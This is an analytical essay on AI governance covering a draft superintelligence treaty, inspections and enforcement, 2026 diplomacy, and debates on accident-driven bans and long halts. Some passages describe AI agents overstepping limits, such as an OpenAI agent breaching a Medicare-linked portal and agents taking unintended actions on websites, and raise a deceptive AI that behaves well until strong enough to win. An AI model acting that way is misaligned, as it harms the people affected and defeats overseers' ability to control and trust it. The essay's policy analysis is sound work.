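A research ban would be much harder to police than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in each other's countries, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft also cites a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists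 to do peaceful work. These measures might keep well-known experts out of secret projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a different approach to AI.

American courts might also object to a ban on publishing and teaching AI research. Bernstein persuaded two courts that officials could not require a licence to publish encryption code, and this ban would restrict far more speech. The draft cites an American rule that makes certain nuclear information secret as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone outside government. In 1979 the government tried to use the rule against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

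The most serious problem has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They assumed the models of August 2025 were too weak to help create superintelligence just by running. By late 2026, leading laboratories were using their models for a growing share of their research. A permitted model on permitted chips could therefore do forbidden research, and inspectors would have to read the model's work to detect it. The draft lets anyone keep 16 chips, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Scher and colleagues warned that delay might make this kind of monitoring impossible.

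### Catching a secret project

The treaty would rely heavily on members' own spies, and members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them. It would also protect whistleblowers. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them, and other countries would offer asylum to them and their families. This would make it easier for someone like Pasechnik to come forward early.

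The council could order an inspection of any suspected site if there was credible evidence of a violation. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of itself. An inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant to reassure those two countries about each other. The draft borrows the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues do give both countries full access to the Technical Body's data for their own investigations.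 A veto would also look very suspicious, but it wouldn't show anyone what was inside the building.

### From questions to air strikes

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the accused country give up chips, or call for sanctions. The next steps would be visa bans, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

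As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could act without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, keep the damage proportionate and stop once the threat was over, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The council would review the action afterwards, but it would again decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any condemnation of their own actions.

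The same threat applies to countries that never joined. They could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, though they might rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could keep and use chips under supervision, which gives other governments a reason to join.

The draft justifies attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", so it is hard to apply to a data centre that has not been used in one. Members would also agree not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to comply.

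Scher and colleagues cite two precedents from Iran: the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes of June 2025. An attack on a data centre could end inspections, as those strikes did, and copies of the model weights might survive elsewhere.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries rely on the threat of sabotage, without such a treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert interference and if necessary by bombing. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

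This approach needs no signed agreement and little trust. But without inspectors, a government might miss a hidden project or mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. It would also have to guess how far it could take its own AI development before a rival attacked. The MIRI draft sets the same limit for everyone, 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and provides a way to check compliance before anyone uses force.

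Both plans depend on threats that are hard to believe when one nuclear power makes them against another. The United States might bomb a data centre in a small country, but bombing one in China could start a nuclear war. If China broke the treaty, the United States would most likely respond by resuming its own frontier training, and each country would comply mainly out of fear of the resulting race.

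### How well treaties work

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a study of treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties, converted the results to a common statistical scale, and pooled the 82 of higher quality.

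Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those fields, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also tended to do better when fewer countries negotiated them.

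These findings support the draft's use of penalties and its plan to start with two governments. They offer less support for inspections, but a penalty is useless if nobody detects the violation, so oversight may matter more when combined with enforcement than alone. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

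The study is weaker evidence about arms control than about most other subjects. It included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the Soviet-American missile agreements that the draft often copies. A treaty's success is also hard to measure when success means that something didn't happen. To evaluate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, researchers would need to know how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without it.

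### Leaving the treaty and lifting the halt

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear treaty. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties.

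The conditions would stop a country from preparing during the notice period if it obeyed them, but a country that had decided to race might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. These would make leaving the treaty much harder, but few governments would want a rival to have that power over their economy.

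The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue what people want, and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify who would decide whether researchers agreed. The council can change the treaty only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. A new American president could not loosen the limits unilaterally, the way presidents have loosened limits on chip exports, but could still withdraw from the treaty.

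### Would the United States and China agree?

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that leaders who understood this would find the political will to stop. They accept that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and many people think the two countries never will.

Whether they are right depends on whether leaders think they could control a superintelligence. If both governments think it would escape its makers' control, neither gains by cheating, and each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped. If either government thinks it could keep control, cheating might give it lasting power over everyone else, and perhaps no realistic inspection system would then be reassuring enough.

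Each country could also see itself as the loser. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would have to stop while its best models were still behind, and let American inspectors into its data centres.

They therefore suggest that the two governments start small, with joint declarations that include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Later the governments would tell each other about their data centres and large training runs, then test inspection methods, and only then adopt the full treaty. The two governments already agreed in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

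Gradual steps are a sensible way to build trust, but they take time. The START treaty on nuclear missiles took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Over nine years, even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 20,000.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments were still far from negotiating a cap. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

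Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

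Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. It would also go through the UN, and Poirier and Hoffman found no measurable effects from treaties negotiated through UN agencies. Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, mainly to help poorer countries. Spreading chips more widely would make a cap harder to enforce, unless inspectors monitored the pools from the start.

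The American government has shown little interest in international control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. At home, Trump has preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose one.

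China has been friendlier to international bodies than the United States has. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, though he put much of the emphasis on sharing the technology. China risks little by supporting global rules while the United States opposes them, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a cap or foreign inspectors. The MIRI treaty would also need a new AI regulator with access to data centres in both countries, which goes against the G20 principles both endorsed in September.

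## The argument that only a political upheaval could change course

By early December 2026, no government had adopted a cap, ban or treaty against superintelligence. Some people see this as a sign that ordinary politics can't produce one. They could mean that only a political upheaval would impose strict limits, that only a drastic change in how the world is governed would keep them in place, or that only another upheaval would remove them once entrenched.

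Philosophers writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI* have made the fullest arguments about forcing governments to act. They ask what kind of shock would lead to a ban on AI research and whether anyone may deliberately let such a shock happen, but they do not call for a revolution.

### Bans that follow accidents

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Extremely powerful AI may prove too hard to build. Humanity may ban the research, which they call a "cultural plateau". Powerful AI systems may have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is

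0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 per cent.

Companies and governments racing to build AI have little reason to stop because of an argument, so Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most likely routes to a ban. But most safety work aims to prevent accidents, so it could also prevent a ban. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. The city survives, so nobody stops the research, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

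They recommend "accident leveraging", or using accidents and near-accidents to win support for a ban. They say this may be a reason to favor liability after an accident over licensing before a release, since licensing prevents more accidents. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, because preventing any single one may barely change the chance of a ban.

In their own model, the result depends heavily on what engineers learn from preventing accidents. If preventing one lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 40 per cent, the risk of destruction rises from 6.25 to 7.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if the same work also raises the chance of controlling powerful AI from 50 to 60 per cent, the risk is 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), slightly lower than at the start. These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument fails if preventing small accidents teaches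 people enough about preventing large ones.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think it does teach people something, and they raise several other objections. A strategy that makes serious accidents more likely would harm people now for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. Companies could describe a small accident as a glitch they had fixed, while a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning shot. Advocates who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they demanded a ban afterwards.

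Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* sharpens the ethical objection with the example of a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely because he hopes an accident will build support for a ban. On some moral views, he is using the victims as a mere means to help others. A regulator who relaxed the same rules to promote economic growth would not intend the harm, so his decision might be permissible. But then nobody would be aiming for an accident of the right size, so humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

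Vredenburgh also points out that some dangers build up without any accident. Banks ran down their cash reserves for decades before the financial crisis, and the system coped with shocks until it reached a tipping point. Society could gradually come to depend on AI in the same way. Each new system would add only a little risk, so a government that judged them one at a time might approve every one. She suggests measuring how vulnerable society has become, much as central banks now test whether banks could survive a crisis.

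Preventing accidents and learning from them conflict less than they seem to. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a near-accident could be enough to produce a ban. If the law required companies to report near-accidents promptly, the public would get much of the warning an accident gives without anyone being harmed.

### What the rogue agents changed

The AI incidents of 2026 are a partial test of this. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some American government sites. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes growing global unease after a series of hacking incidents. The disclosures weaken the objection that dangerous AI would give no warning, though a more capable system might hide its actions better.

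The clearest political response came in Australia, where the government had already been planning AI laws. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to regulate data centres' use of power and water and to protect copyright, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026). In a government statement, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton also promised national AI standards that would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres.

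Neither Albanese nor the public yet knew that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Officials were also slow, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The government's plans changed quickly after that. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a regulator to enforce them. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian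 Express, describes the regulator as a response to the breach.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply to a company whose model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

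Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, but it was enough to make the government add a safety regulator to a programme that had focused on data centres and copyright. This supports the idea that accidents drive policy, but it also suggests that they need not kill anyone to do so. The government was moved to act by learning of the breach, about three months after it happened.

But the response was much milder than a ban. Like the European and American disclosure laws, the planned rules would not limit how capable a model may become. They are based on the idea that better security and reporting can fix the problem, which is roughly what Sterri and Skjelbred expect companies to argue after an accident. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review should give Australians "an enormous sense of confidence" in their cybersecurity agencies.

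The Australian plans were not yet law in early December. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) indicated in September that new AI laws would start in 2027. In the United States, supporters of a ban and of binding safety standards cited similar incidents, but Congress had passed neither. The incidents changed legislators' proposals much faster than companies' legal obligations.

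### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred would instead use unemployment to build a movement for a ban. If AI replaced workers quickly in many occupations, retraining could not keep up, and some people might not retrain because they expected AI to take their next job too. Anger like that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, could then spread through unions and perhaps to small business owners. Unions are larger than AI safety groups and may be better at coordinating across borders. They would demand that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened jobs, which would incidentally prevent superintelligence.

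Whether such an upheaval happens depends on how quickly jobs disappear. If they disappear gradually, new ones have time to emerge and governments can calm people with small concessions. Workers may also blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

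They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than allowing accidents. Society usually lets employers replace workers with machines, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. But the comparison is weak because an employer who buys a machine wants cheaper production, while someone following this strategy wants workers to suffer enough to revolt. Vredenburgh's objection to the regulator who hopes for an accident applies here too.

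The plan also requires secrecy. Some safety advocates would speed up automation while others organised the people it harmed, and if unions found out, they would be unlikely to trust the organisers. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge this problem, which publishing the plan in a journal probably made worse.

Another difficulty is that AI could become dangerous before most businesses have adopted it. Proponents reply that developers need enormous investments and that investors will want to see profitable products first, so rapid automation should arrive before the most dangerous models do. This was a reasonable expectation, but a laboratory with enough money could use its models to build better ones without first replacing millions of office workers.

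Recent job figures look more like the gradual change that Sterri and Skjelbred fear would prevent a revolt. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and graduates who can't find a first job have no workplace to organise or former employer to blame. The study names AI only as a possible cause.

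Unions have so far asked for less than a ban. The ACTU, Australia's trade union federation, supports the country's planned AI regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*. This is only one country's union movement, but it shows how a government might satisfy unions with ordinary regulation. A worldwide movement would also need support in China, where unions must belong to an official federation. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, notes that the Chinese public was among the most optimistic about AI.

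Some pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. Thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece that opposes a pause. These employees can act without first losing their jobs, and they would be hard to replace if they went on strike.

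### What voters did in November

American voters were most effective when they opposed data centres. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local ballot measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction. Opponents of data centres were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

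Voters thus restricted the construction of AI data centers without changing the political system. Residents can refuse a data center even if they disagree about superintelligence, and local opposition also delayed some nuclear plants. If enough places refused, American companies would have to pay more for sites or wait longer for computing power.

But a company that can't build in one county can try another, or go abroad. Many opponents might also accept a data centre that paid for its own power and used little water. So the votes show that people can organise against the industry, but they are weak evidence that they support a ban on superintelligence.

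The congressional elections on the same day gave Democrats control of the next Congress. From January they can make executives testify and decide which AI bills get hearings. President Trump can still veto bills and the industry can still lobby against them, so the elections improved the chances of stricter testing or licensing much more than the chances of a ban.

Public pressure could grow much stronger without a political rupture. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. The essay is fairly pessimistic about restraint but does not rule out extraordinary efforts by existing governments. The strategies of using accidents and job losses also end with existing governments adopting a ban, so neither requires a rupture, even if millions of people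 strike first.

A political upheaval would be necessary only if governments refused to act however strong the pressure became. The pressure in 2026 was far too weak to test whether they would. Unions had not called general strikes for a ban, and no national election had been fought mainly over superintelligence.

### Would a lasting halt need a police state?

Ordinary politics might not be able to sustain a ban even if it produced one. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite halt would probably require "a worldwide police state", as AI Impacts quotes him. He pointed out that countries have never managed to eliminate tax havens, because a country can gain so much by staying out of an agreement. He thought a country that developed AI alone could gain far more. Belrose considers a global halt unlikely, but fears that the government needed to enforce one would greatly increase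 the risk of permanent tyranny.

Both worry that AI will keep getting cheaper to build, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary people as well as large companies. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years. Over ten years, that makes it 2⁴ = 16 times cheaper. If better methods also cut the compute needed threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI treaty, the price of a training run that costs $1 billion today would fall to

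$1 billion ÷ (16 × 3¹⁰) = about $1,100.

Millions of people could afford that, and only very intrusive surveillance could stop them all.

However, Heninger argues in the AI Impacts essay that a halt would slow these trends. If it froze progress in chips and cut the yearly gain from better methods to a factor of 1.5, the same run would still cost about $17 million after ten years. Police could look for projects of that size without watching everyone. But after fifty years, the run would cost less than $2. A halt could last that long without mass surveillance only if it stopped research almost completely or kept suitable chips out of private hands.

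The disagreement is partly about how long "indefinite" means. Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might achieve a 50-year halt, and doubts only that it could last for 1,000 years. Heninger has evidence for pauses of about 50 years, which he considers useful for judging whether one could last a century. He admits there is much less evidence about a thousand years, but he doesn't think a police state would do better, because its officials and soldiers must believe in it, or at least be willing to keep serving it. If a new generation stops believing, the state's power to punish people will not save it. The Soviet Union collapsed after about 70 years despite its powerful secret police.

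This is a good reply to the claim that force lasts longer than persuasion. It is less helpful for judging whether persuasion would work, because each generation would have to keep refusing a technology that could make it rich. Heninger points out that policymakers can't be sure these riches are real, since promoters of many technologies make similar promises. That point was more convincing in 2023 than it is today, now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics and brought its developers enormous revenue.

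A halt doesn't have to last 1,000 years to be useful, though. Sterri and Skjelbred include temporary bans that give researchers time to learn how to control AI, and the MIRI treaty also allows its halt to end. If the research took 30 years, inspecting chips and large data centres might be enough, without a police state. If researchers never succeeded, Barnett's problem would return.

People who weigh these dangers also disagree about how bad a future without advanced AI would be. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's review of the debate, reports that even participants who thought AI might destroy the world could not agree on whether a pause would help. Alexander estimated a 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy the world. But without AI, he saw at least a 50 per cent chance that within a century humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" because of threats such as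 engineered diseases, economic decline and authoritarian government. Heninger takes these threats seriously but thinks 50 per cent is far too high, and notes that people can work on disease, growth and freedom without building superintelligence.

Belrose's view depends heavily on her optimism about alignment. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and she argues that this makes it much easier to shape an AI system's motives than a child's. Someone who agrees with her would see little reason to risk tyranny to halt AI development. People who think AI will probably destroy humanity might accept even a fairly high risk of tyranny, but they would still have reason to prefer chip inspections to a world government.

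### Limits that outlast their purpose

Some arguments in this debate suggest that only an upheaval could remove a ban, though none of the participants claims this. A permanent tyranny, for example, could not be voted out. Barnett also describes a less dramatic way for a halt to become entrenched. He expects governments to extend a temporary AI pause because nobody could prove that the next system was safe. Germany's suspension of some nuclear operations after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months, but it became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power.

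The delay itself could make the ban harder to lift. If chips kept improving during the halt, developers would have 16 times as much computing power per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Once the ban ended, they could build far more capable systems almost at once, without learning from the steps in between. A cautious government would therefore have good reason to extend the ban again. Belrose accepts that lifting it gradually would help, but doubts that governments would do this carefully.

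This shows how a ban could last too long, but not that ending it would take a revolution. Congress loosened American nuclear rules after more than 40 years, and a new American president could withdraw the country from the MIRI treaty by giving 12 months' notice. Under a worldwide AI ban, fewer companies would be left to lobby for change than there were under the nuclear rules, and they could not point to a foreign competitor. But people would still want better medicine and higher incomes, and candidates could promise to lift the ban.

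The claim is much stronger if the people who enforce the ban keep advanced AI for themselves. Cappelen and colleagues mention that decision-makers might ban further development to protect their own power. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI could use it to monitor opponents, run its agencies and perhaps control weapons. It would need far fewer loyal police and officials, so Heninger's point that a regime must persuade each generation might no longer hold. An upheaval might then be the only way to remove the restriction, but it would be very unlikely to succeed.

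A treaty can reduce this danger by applying the same limits to its enforcers. The MIRI draft caps training in the United States and China, though with lighter checks on military sites. Countries could also make the inspectors answer to several governments and have the ban expire unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date would make the ban more likely to lapse by accident, so it would suit a temporary halt better than a permanent one.

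### Who would inherit the data centres?

People who hope that an upheaval would stop superintelligence can't choose who takes power afterward, though they usually imagine a new government that agrees with them. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that rapid unemployment could lead to a fascist or authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation less likely and so a ban harder to achieve. They also expect higher risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics if countries become less stable. Their strategy depends on unemployment rising enough to alarm workers but not enough to bring down the political system, and nobody knows how to stop the rise at that point.

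The winners of a violent struggle would also take over the data centres, the models and perhaps the staff. They would have enemies at home and probably abroad, and advanced AI could help them against both. A new government might therefore nationalise the laboratories instead of closing them. South Africa's outgoing government dismantled its nuclear weapons before it gave up power, but AI developers have no plans to delete their models before a change of regime, and they might not have time to do so in a revolution.

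An upheaval would also put existing safeguards at risk. European inspectors and American state regulators depend on courts, budgets and officials whose orders companies obey. If those stopped working, a company could continue its training runs without reporting to anyone. The Soviet collapse suggests that a new government could also lose control of dangerous material, which here would include copies of the model weights.

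An upheaval in one country would also leave the others free to continue. China would have little reason to sign a treaty with an American government that might fall within months, and American leaders would be just as wary of a new government in Beijing. Each would want to know who controlled the other country's chips and whether local commanders there would admit inspectors. Even if the new leaders wanted a halt, they might need years to rebuild enough authority to enforce one.
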